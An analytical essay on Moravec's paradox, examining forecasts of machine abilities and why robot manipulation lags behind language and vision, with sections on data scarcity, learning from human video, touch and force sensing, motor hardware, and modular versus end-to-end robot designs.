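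The selection argument holds against broad claims that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines, but it works less well against Moravec's original comparison. In 1966 Papert assigned the problem of vision to a group of summer workers, and in 1970 he and Minsky named visually controlled manipulation as an immediate goal. They chose seeing and grasping before they knew how hard these tasks would be, and they expected quick results. So selection after the fact can't explain why vision and manipulation took so much longer than checkers.

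A few well-known surprises don't show that evolutionary age was the cause. A better test would use a list of tasks compiled for another purpose. Raters would judge how old each skill was without considering what machines could do, and researchers would compare these ratings with the dates when machines matched people.

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, did part of this. Jacob Schaal took about 19,000 tasks from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and had three AI models score them on four factors from Erdil's theory:

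- how much people differ in performance
- how much training data exists
- how much of the skill is tacit, or hard to put into words
- how far the brain's methods are ahead of those of neural networks.

Management, technical and scientific jobs came out as the easiest to automate, and maintenance, farming and construction as the hardest.

Schaal's scores correlated at 0.72 with an earlier index, which also included ratings by an AI model. This agreement does not show that either set of predictions is correct, because Schaal did not compare the scores with what machines later learned to do. The AI models' training data probably also included a great deal about Moravec's paradox, so their ratings may reflect it rather than an independent assessment of each task. And O\*NET lists only paid work, which leaves out tasks too easy for anyone to pay for and tasks that nobody can do.

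Economists have nevertheless begun to build on the paradox. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) assumes that physical tasks will remain expensive or impossible to automate, which nobody has tested properly. Bara shows that, under this assumption, workers would keep a share of national income even if machines did all the mental work.

### Vision improved before language

Even without a fair sample of tasks, we can check whether abilities arrived in the order of their age. This table uses rough evolutionary and historical dates:

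| Ability | Approximate age | When machines became good at it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1,500 years | 1990s |
| Written arithmetic | 5,000 years | 1940s |
| Language | At least 100,000 years | 2020–2025 |
| Grasping with primate hands | 60 million years | Still unreliable in 2026 |
| Walking on land | More than 350 million years | 2020s |
| Recognising objects by sight | 500 million years | 2012–2020 |

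If older abilities were always harder, the dates on the right would get later towards the bottom. They do so only broadly, in that chess and arithmetic came before everything else. Among the four everyday abilities, the oldest improved first. Hands evolved much later than legs, but humanoid robots run far better than they use their hands.

The amount of computing doesn't follow the age of the skill either. Vision is far older than language, but its breakthrough took far less computing. AlexNet's two graphics cards could do at most about 3 × 10¹² operations a second together, so its six days of training took less than 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. GPT-3's training took nearly 200,000 times as many.

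A defender of Moravec could answer that putting names to photographs isn't the ancient skill. Animals evolved to judge where things are and how to reach or avoid them, and machines are still worse at this. For example, Claude Mythos Preview did much better at controlling a simulated arm when a red cross in the picture helped it locate objects. The distinction is reasonable, but if people decide that a task was never real vision as soon as machines master it, no evidence could count against the theory.

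People have already reclassified some tasks in this way. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* lists translation among the tasks that turned out to be relatively easy for machines, though the ALPAC committee had found it too hard for them in 1966. Narayanan points out that computer vision was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until the breakthrough of 2012.

Another possible answer is that language isn't really a recent skill. Moravec wrote that reasoning works only because much older, mostly unconscious knowledge of the world supports it. A program that writes sensibly about cups must know something about how cups behave, so perhaps machines had to acquire older kinds of knowledge before they could use language. But most human skills also depend on older knowledge. If language can be classed as either old or new, the theory can't predict when machines will acquire it.

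The case for Moravec's argument is stronger when based on current levels of ability than on the dates of breakthroughs. Most of the models' mistakes on Humanity's First Exam, Google's 2026 test of questions that people find easy, came from interpreting pictures, yet the best models could write fluently on almost any subject. Vision started improving first, but language is now arguably ahead, as Moravec's argument would suggest. However, Moravec didn't specify whether his argument concerned the first breakthrough or the final level.

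### Forecasts with dates

Forecasts are a stricter test because no one could adjust them to fit the results. In 1991, Moravec predicted that robots able to handle most objects would appear between 2000 and 2010, followed by robots that learned from reward and punishment between 2010 and 2020, robots that practised in simulation between 2020 and 2030, and robots that reasoned about the world like humans between 2030 and 2040.

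He was roughly right about learning and simulation. Google's robot arms learned to grasp by reinforcement learning in 2018, and OpenAI's robot hand practised with a simulated Rubik's cube in 2019. He was wrong about the first stage, since robots still can't reliably handle most objects. He thought a billion operations a second would be enough for that stage, but many later robots had a thousand times as much computing power. He also listed neural networks among the fads that produced simple demonstrations and then got stuck on real problems.

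The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane reached a similar view of perception without using evolution. *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles* describes how they placed jobs on a spectrum in 2004, from tasks that need only well-understood rules, such as arithmetic, to tasks that need pattern recognition, such as driving. Levy and Murnane wrote that it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules that can replicate a driver's behavior" in a left turn across oncoming traffic.

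Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, treat this as a failed forecast because Google announced in 2010, six years later, that it had modified several cars to drive themselves, but the forecast was only partly wrong. Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write down all the rules, though they did not foresee that programs could learn to drive from data. Their timing was also better than Google's announcement suggests, since driverless taxis were still limited to certain cities in 2026.

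Frey and Osborne quote a 2003 paper in which David Autor and colleagues gave city driving and reading handwriting on a cheque as examples of tasks that don't follow explicit rules. By then, banks had been using LeCun's cheque reader for seven years. Both cases show the same error of assuming that a computer can do only what someone can explain to it.

Frey and Osborne themselves expected machine learning to automate almost any task with enough data, apart from three groups. Over the next decade or two, they thought, computers would be unlikely to replace people in work that required complex perception and manipulation, creativity or social intelligence. Thirteen years later, their record is mixed:

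- *Manipulation.* They were right so far. They named irregular objects, cluttered homes and recovery from mistakes as the main obstacles, and all three still cause trouble.
- *Creativity and social intelligence.* Computers improved much faster than they expected. As evidence of the difficulty, they noted that chat programs kept failing the Turing test, which GPT-4.5 passed in 2025. This doesn't mean that creative or social jobs have disappeared, since a job involves more than producing text.
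- *Driving.* They said that truck driving would soon be automated, which was too optimistic.
- *Programming.* They suggested that programs might eventually learn to write software from large collections of code, which is what happened.

Frey and Osborne started from the assumption that programmers have to write rules for every situation, which Erdil criticises, but they went on to argue that large data sets had removed much of that limit. Their more serious mistake was to treat creativity, conversation and manipulation as similarly difficult. By Moravec's argument, manipulation should differ in difficulty from the other two, or at least from creative work that needs no physical skill.

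*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed AI researchers, who expected machines to outperform people at translation by 2024, school essays by 2026, truck driving by 2027, writing a bestselling book by 2049 and surgery by 2053. The forecast for essays was slightly too late, since ChatGPT could write a passable one in 2022. Surgery comes last on this list, as the evolutionary argument implies, but the order is hard to judge because much of the list is still in the future.

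*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives answers from a 2019 survey that included laundry. The researchers estimated how many years it would take for machines to have a 50% chance of reaching each milestone:

| Milestone | Median | Range of answers | Number of answers | Median as a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 5 years | 2–10 | 3 | 2024 |
| Human-level translation | 10 years | 1–200 | 9 | 2029 |
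| Write a history essay | 25 years | 5–50 | 4 | 2044 |

The researchers expected machines to fold laundry 20 years before they could write essays, but essay writing came first. As of February 2026, no robot in commercial use could fold the full range of ordinary clothes. Moravec's paradox would have been a better guide than these researchers' intuitions. But three or four answers per question are far too few to represent the field, and the researchers disagreed widely, with estimates for translation ranging from one year to 200.

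People who believed in the paradox could also underestimate robots. In *Can robotics take off like GenAI?*, Lambert (2023) expected robots to improve slowly at particular jobs, as self-driving cars had, and thought getting them to work in new surroundings was much harder than getting a language model to switch languages. He wrote that language models could tell a robot what to do but not how to move. By April 2026 the robot model π0.7 could follow instructions in kitchens it had never seen and fold shirts with arms it had never used for folding, though not reliably. Lambert himself had pointed out the underlying weakness, that the paradox rests on observation, not on a theory of why movement is hard.

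In December 2024 Erdil predicted that AI would first automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and parts of senior management. He expected it to automate the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later. Two years later, a mathematician has used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and AI models can complete software tasks that take a person a week, while robots still have difficulty with screws and cables.

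This is a good result for Erdil, but the predictions were easy to make. Language models were already far ahead of robots in 2024, so anyone who extended the existing trends would have produced much the same list. His theory also counts plentiful data as a cause of early progress, so correct predictions don't necessarily support the evolutionary half of the theory.

Skills that are old but have plenty of data can help separate the two causes. Recognising faces is one, since monkeys do it too and photographs of faces are easy to collect. Computers could detect faces quickly and fairly accurately by 2001, long before they could write a coherent paragraph. In this case at least, having enough examples mattered more than the age of the skill.

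## Data, touch and hardware as explanations

Photographs of faces are easy to collect, but recordings of robots handling objects are scarce, and many roboticists think this shortage is the main reason manipulation fell behind vision and language. Others blame the lack of a sense of touch, or motors and hands that aren't good enough. If the shortage of data is the cause, companies could make progress by recording more, but that won't help much if the hands are too weak or can't feel anything.

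### The 100,000-year gap

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), he compared the training data of robots with that of large vision-language models. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images that such a model learns from. The largest reported robot data set held about one year of recordings and had taken almost a year to collect, so at that rate robots would need about 100,000 years to catch up.

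Both figures are rough. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg gives the same 100,000 years for text alone. Someone reading 250 words a minute nonstop for that long would read about 13 trillion words, a plausible amount for a recent language model. The robot figure probably refers to Physical Intelligence, which collected about 10,000 hours of data in a year for its first model, according to *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*. That is slightly more than the 8,766 hours in a year.

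Teleoperation is slow because eight hours of work produces only eight hours of data. But the 100,000-year wait also assumes that the number of robots and operators never grows. Suppose instead that they record one year of data in the first year and double the amount every year. After *n* years, they have 2ⁿ − 1 years of data:

| Year | Data recorded that year | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
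| 5 | 16 years | 31 years |
| 10 | 512 years | 1,023 years |
| 17 | 65,536 years | 131,071 years |

With yearly doubling, the gap would close in about 17 years. The last year would require almost 200,000 robots on eight-hour shifts. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of a low-cost recording station at about $20,000, so the equipment would cost about $4 billion. With the wages of 200,000 operators added, this would be expensive but not impossible.

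Some companies already collect data much faster than Goldberg's rate of one year of data per year. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of recordings (about 31 years), with more than 10,000 hours added each week (about 59 years of data per year). If that rate doubled every year, the gap would close in about 11 years.

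Generalist concluded that robotics was "no longer limited by data", which is premature because 31 years of data is a tiny fraction of 100,000 years. The company also said that its collection was speeding up, but its total of just over 500,000 hours by April 2026 implies a rate of roughly 10,000 hours a week since November, so the published totals don't show much acceleration. Generalist also says that the basic training of both its models used recordings from devices that people wear on their hands, with no robots involved, so most of this was not robot data in Goldberg's sense.

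It is also unclear whether robots need 100,000 years of data. GPT-3 could write convincing news stories after training on text that would take a person about 1,700 years to read. People need far less data than language models do. *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates that a person encounters about 200 million pieces of text or speech by adulthood, compared with tens or hundreds of trillions for a leading language model. Goldberg expects robots to need more data than language models because their task is more complex, but nobody has evidence for a particular number.

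Hours are a poor measure of robot data because they don't account for the variety of tasks. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, recorded 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. That is far more than the one-year data set in his comparison, but it all comes from the same kind of job, at about seven seconds per package, and would be little help to a robot that had to fold laundry. The developers of π0.7 also found that the variety of tasks in their data mattered, not just the amount.

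### Learning from videos of people

Videos of people at work are varied and much cheaper to collect than robot recordings. *HumanNet* (Deng and Zhou, 2026) describes a million hours of video, some from cameras that people wore and some from cameras pointed at them. In August, DYNA Robotics (2026) announced DYNA-2, a robot model that began its training on a million hours of first-person video. The company calls this 170 years of experience, assuming 16 waking hours a day. Played continuously, the footage would last 114 years, or about 0.1% of Goldberg's 100,000 years.

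Video contains none of the motor commands that teleoperation records, so an hour of it isn't equivalent to an hour of robot data. Software has to estimate where the person's hand was and then work out how a robot with a different hand could do the same thing.

The estimates contain errors. If a 19 cm hand is 60 cm from the camera and the software assumes it is 18 cm long, the software will place it about 3 cm too close. Headsets with better tracking reduce such errors, but most video on the internet comes from ordinary cameras. Goldberg doubts that anyone will be able to recover precise finger movements from such video in the foreseeable future. Cameras also don't directly record how hard the fingers press.

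Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, dealt with the lack of commands in three stages:

1. Software located 21 points on each hand in most of a 20,854-hour collection of video. It then calculated which joint angles would put a robot hand, with 22 movable joints, into a similar pose. The model learned to predict these angles and the movements of the wrist.
2. The model trained on 344 tabletop tasks that both people and robots had performed in front of matching cameras. This stage used about 50 hours of human recordings and only four hours of robot data.
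3. The model learned each test task from up to 100 robot demonstrations.

The four hours of robot data greatly improved results when later robot demonstrations were scarce. After one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, the model folded a shirt in 88% of trials. Models that skipped either the first or the second stage failed. Human video therefore made the robot data more useful but did not replace it.

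Several teams have tested whether more video helps. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, added 45,900 hours of it to a fixed 14,600 hours of robot data. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoStudy*, varied the amount from about 18 hours to 1,850, again with the robot data fixed. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* gives DYNA's results for four amounts of video:

| Test | Hours of human video | Result | Gain per tenfold increase |
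|---|---|---|---|
| EgoScale, average share of task completed | 1,000 to 20,000 | 30% to 71% | 32 points |
| DYNA-2, score on 14 tasks | 1,000 to 1 million | 20% to 53% | 11 points |
| EgoStudy, success in simulation | 18 to 1,850 | 38.3% to 43.8% | 3 points |
| Open-HumanWAM, success on 20 new real tasks | 0 to 45,900 | 20.0% to 30.5% | – |

More video helped in every case, but the gains varied widely, partly because the tasks and scoring differed. The EgoStudy gain was measured over 240 trials per model and could be due to chance, although a second type of model improved by a similar amount. DYNA's figures come from the company that sells the robots.

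If DYNA-2's trend continued, another 22 points would take 100 million hours of video, or 11,400 years. However, averages can hide sudden changes. DYNA-2 never turned a key in a lockbox when trained on up to 100,000 hours of video, but succeeded 90% of the time when trained on a million.

Zheng and colleagues also fitted a formula to their model's error in predicting human hand movements:

*L* = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(*D*)

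They give *D* as the number of hours, but the error would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. The formula makes sense if *D* is in thousands of hours, and the error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000. Even then, the error would reach zero at about 3 million hours, so the improvement has to slow down before that.

Estimates of how useful human video is compared with robot data also vary. Deng and Zhou found that 1,000 hours of human video were about as useful as 100 hours of robot data. *HumanScale*, from the same research group, compared 5,000 hours of each and found that the human video was better, especially for tasks that the robot had not practised. The two studies used different models and different robot data, so neither gives a general conversion rate between the two. The human video in the second study covered many more objects, actions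 and places than the robot data, which probably explains the result.

Yuan and colleagues found similar evidence that varied data helps. Models trained on a single collection of human video had errors 2.8 to 5.7 times as large as those of models trained on a similar amount of mixed video. They also found that more video improved the model's predictions of where a robot's wrist should go, but did not consistently improve its predictions of wrist rotation or finger position.

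This suggests that video is better for teaching robots to reach for objects than to handle them. The EgoScale results, which included delicate finger work, seem to conflict with this. But Zheng and colleagues used over ten times as much video for EgoScale and trained their model on joint angles instead of fingertip positions. When they tried fingertip positions, the robot's grasps became less stable.

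Yuan's finger results fit two explanations. The software may track fingers too inaccurately, or the model may need touch data. Researchers could tell these apart by recording the same activities with gloves that track fingers precisely but do not measure touch. If the finger predictions then improved with more data, that would mean inaccurate tracking was the problem.

### Walking and running as a natural experiment

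Developers of walking robots have had almost unlimited practice data for years, because they can simulate walking well. At a robotics contest in 2015, humanoids were constantly falling over. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) reports that engineers have since stopped writing equations for each movement. They now train a neural network by reinforcement learning in huge numbers of simulated runs, then transfer it to the robot.

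Robots' motors also changed. Sangbae Kim of MIT developed electric motors that give way slightly when something hits them. Kim says researchers had tried reinforcement learning before, but a robot with conventional motors broke whenever it made a mistake. In August 2026, a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, 0.72 seconds faster than Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58.

A running or dancing robot mostly touches the floor, and "the floor doesn't do anything", as Brian Machado, chief executive of the robot company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI. When a robot touches an object, the result depends on details that are very hard to measure, such as microscopic roughness and slight changes of shape.

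Suppose that a robot lifts a 400-gram glass of water between two fingertips. The glass weighs about 3.9 newtons. Friction at each fingertip can support at most the squeezing force times the coefficient of friction, so the robot needs:

squeezing force = weight / (2 × coefficient of friction)

| Glass | Assumed coefficient of friction | Force needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.5 | 3.9 newtons |
| Damp | 0.3 | 6.5 newtons |
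| Wet | 0.2 | 9.8 newtons |

A robot that learned in simulation to grip dry glasses with 5 newtons would drop a wet one. This is a simple case of the sim-to-real gap. Developers can vary the friction in the simulation, as OpenAI did for its Rubik's cube hand, and the robot might then learn to use 10 newtons every time. That would hold both wet and dry glasses, but it might crush a paper cup. A person can start gently and grip harder if they feel the glass slip.

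Walking is imperfect evidence for the data explanation, because robots got better motors at about the same time as better training. Kim says that reinforcement learning solved much of the problem but the hardware made it possible. Walking also isn't completely solved. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics and Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, told Quanta Magazine that their companies' humanoids still couldn't be relied on to manage every staircase and door.

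An accurate simulator of contact would provide a clearer test of these explanations. Robots could practise handling objects in simulation as easily as they practise walking, with the same hands and sensors. If they quickly became good at it, a lack of practice was the main problem.

### Touch and force

Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argues that more video won't be enough to teach robots dexterity because it leaves out what hands feel. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to the tiny vibrations of an object that has begun to slip.

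Brooks describes a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she repeatedly failed to pick up a match, and the task took four times as long.

The demonstration shows that touch matters to someone who has always relied on it, but a robot could learn a different method from the start. One of Brooks's readers mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that she handles objects very differently from most people and could not do many factory jobs. A camera is no use for some tasks, such as finding the right object in the inside pocket of a bag.

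Brooks also argues that deep learning's earlier successes depended on knowing how to represent the data. Engineers had spent decades learning to record and transmit sound and pictures in forms that people could understand, and convolutional networks copied part of the structure of animal vision. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, send it elsewhere and play it back.

Language models weaken the argument that robots must use touch to handle objects because people do. Many researchers, including Brooks, expected that a machine would need some experience of the physical world before it could use language well, since people learn words partly by seeing and touching things. Language models became fluent from text alone. However, small errors usually matter less in language than in handling objects, where a robot that grips a glass slightly too hard may break it.

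Robots can also measure force through their joints, without sensitive skin. For more than 40 years, roboticists have known how to make an arm behave as if a spring connected it to its target:

force = stiffness × distance from the target

Suppose a robot arm holds a marker against a whiteboard with a force of 2 newtons. An arm that acts like a soft spring, with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, does this by aiming for a point 1 cm behind the surface. If the board is 5 mm closer than the robot's estimate, the force rises to only 3 newtons. A stiff arm, at 10,000 newtons per metre, produces the same 2 newtons by aiming 0.2 mm behind the surface, but the same 5 mm error raises its force to 52 newtons, which would ruin the marker.

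Most current robot models choose positions and leave the force to the motors. Pulkit Agrawal, who studies robot learning at MIT, thinks that robots need to control force directly to work at human speed, because their heavy, stiff arms turn small errors into large forces. Moving slowly avoids this problem. Agrawal compares it to pushing a chair with a car, which a driver can do precisely only at low speed. This may be one reason Physical Intelligence's robots were so slow at Holson's household tasks.

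Frank Park, who co-wrote a standard robotics textbook, told Quanta Magazine that the design of vision-language-action models is "all wrong" and that they should learn about force and acceleration from the beginning. Kuindersma is more moderate. He thinks some useful tasks don't require force control but that a useful humanoid can't depend on position alone, and he points out that videos and human demonstrations omit much of the information needed for force control.

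Robots have nevertheless done more with cameras than many people expected. Physical Intelligence's robot used a key and spread peanut butter without force sensors. In the EgoScale experiments, robots tried to separate one card from a tight stack, unscrew bottle caps and transfer liquid with a syringe. They used three cameras and their joint positions, and training on human video substantially improved their average performance. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, says her team has been surprised by how much this approach can do.

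These robots may use force without measuring it directly. If an operator tells a gripper to close further than an object allows, the motors press harder, and the recording includes that command. The difference between where a finger is and where it was told to go also indicates contact. Videos of people contain neither signal, so missing force information is a bigger problem for human video than for teleoperation.

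To test whether touch is essential, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same demonstrations and give only one the touch readings. If touch is essential, the copy without it should stop improving at some point, however many demonstrations it gets. If data is the main problem, both should keep improving with more demonstrations. In some of the tasks, the robot's hand would have to hide the object from the cameras.

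Agrawal's group has built a device that could supply the recordings. A person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 cm away, and the robot fingers copy the person's. The robot hand records what it touches, and the person feels the forces at the robot hand's joints.

### Motors, heat and hands

The most common robot hand is still a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design that appeared in the mid-1960s. Brooks writes that nobody has built jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for real industrial use. A robot with a two-fingered gripper can't roll a pen between its fingertips, no matter what data it learns from.

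Heat also limits electric motors. A motor's turning force is roughly proportional to its current, but the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current. Carrying twice the load therefore produces about four times the heat, even if the robot is standing still. The flexible motors that improved walking tend to heat up more because they use little gearing, so they need more current to produce the same force at the joint.

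In 2025, researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University found that their humanoid's motors overheated after five to ten minutes, especially when it crouched. An early version of Unitree's G1 could carry a box of about two kilograms for five minutes at most and then had to rest for 30 to 60 minutes. The current version recovers faster, but a warehouse would still need several of them to do the work of one robot that didn't have to rest.

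Russ Tedrake, an MIT roboticist, thinks blaming the hardware is an excuse. He told Quanta Magazine that today's robots are "incredibly capable" when a person controls them remotely. According to *The sample efficiency black hole*, people can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours. Tesla probably used remote operators when its Optimus robots served drinks at an event in 2024, according to Understanding AI. If so, the robots had good enough hardware for the job but lacked the software to do it on their own.

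Operators' success in controlling robots also counts against the touch explanation, since they usually feel little or nothing through the controls. But an operator has handled thousands of objects and can judge by eye that an egg needs a gentler grip than a stone. Their success shows that a robot doesn't need touch sensors while grasping, but not that it could learn the same judgement without ever having felt anything.

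A short demonstration also reveals little about heat or wear. Agility's loose cable caused trouble only after thousands of steps. Such faults help explain why robots are expensive to use and can work only short shifts, but they don't explain why a robot in good condition fails to fold a shirt.

Researchers can estimate the effect of hardware by comparing a person working with bare hands, a person operating a robot, and a model controlling the same robot. A difference between the first two comes from the robot's body, the controls and the lack of touch, while a difference between the operator and the model comes mainly from the software.

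Physical Intelligence's results suggest that how often software causes a robot's failures depends on the task. π0.7 folded shirts with unfamiliar heavy arms about as reliably as expert operators did, so its software can hardly have caused most of the failures. Operators had already completed Holson's household tasks with the company's robots to record training examples, so better software could probably have prevented many of the models' failures on those tasks.

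### Separate modules or one network

Roboticists who agree that data is scarce disagree about whether to build modular or end-to-end systems in the meantime. In a modular design, one program finds the object, another plans a path for the arm, and a third controls the motors. Engineers can test, repair and replace each part separately. An end-to-end design uses one network to turn camera images into motor commands, and training determines the steps in between.

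The modular design of Berkeley's 2010 towel-folding robot made it very reliable with towels but useless for shirts. An end-to-end model can learn to fold shirts from examples without anyone defining a sleeve, but if it drops a shirt, engineers can't easily find out why.

At a conference in Atlanta in May 2025, six roboticists formally debated whether data will solve robotics, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published the arguments in *Data will solve robotics and automation*. Tedrake favours collecting data on a large scale and training large models, as developers of language models did. He helped create the Toyota Research Institute's apple-coring robot, which used that approach.

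Supporters of end-to-end learning often cite Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods given more computing power eventually beat methods that depend on human knowledge, as happened in chess, speech and vision. Brooks objects that people still designed important parts of those systems, such as the convolutional layers in vision networks.

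Goldberg accepts that end-to-end learning will probably win in the long run but thinks engineering is the quickest way to get there. A modular robot can be good enough to sell before anyone has enough data for an end-to-end one. The data it collects while working then improves it and helps it learn related jobs. Ambi's sorting machines drop a package a few times an hour, and a person deals with it. Goldberg has a financial interest in this approach, but Amazon's Vulcan also combines learned vision with movements that engineers designed.

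The best evidence for the other side comes from Generalist's GEN-1, announced in April 2026. On tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones, models trained only on each task's robot data succeeded 19% of the time on average. Generalist's earlier model, GEN-0, reached 64% and GEN-1 reached 99%, after about one hour of robot data per task. GEN-1 also folded 86 T-shirts in a row without help.

A robot with a true success rate as low as about 97% could plausibly produce 86 successes in a row, and a company can choose which run to publish. Generalist also says some tasks it tried did not reach 99%. More data doesn't explain all of the improvement, because GEN-1 also used better training methods. Still, the results show that a robot doesn't need hand-written rules for each task to become reliable at it.

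If Goldberg is right, modular designs should do better when data is scarce, and end-to-end designs should overtake them as data accumulates. Researchers could test this by running both on the same robot and gradually increasing the data. The end-to-end design would probably need more data to overtake the modular one on tasks that engineers understand well, such as moving rigid boxes, than on handling cloth.

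Many robots combine the two approaches. In a test by Zheng and colleagues on a Unitree G1, their model controlled the arms and hands while a separately trained network kept the robot balanced. Generalist calls GEN-1 a system rather than a single model, because its performance also depends on software around the network.
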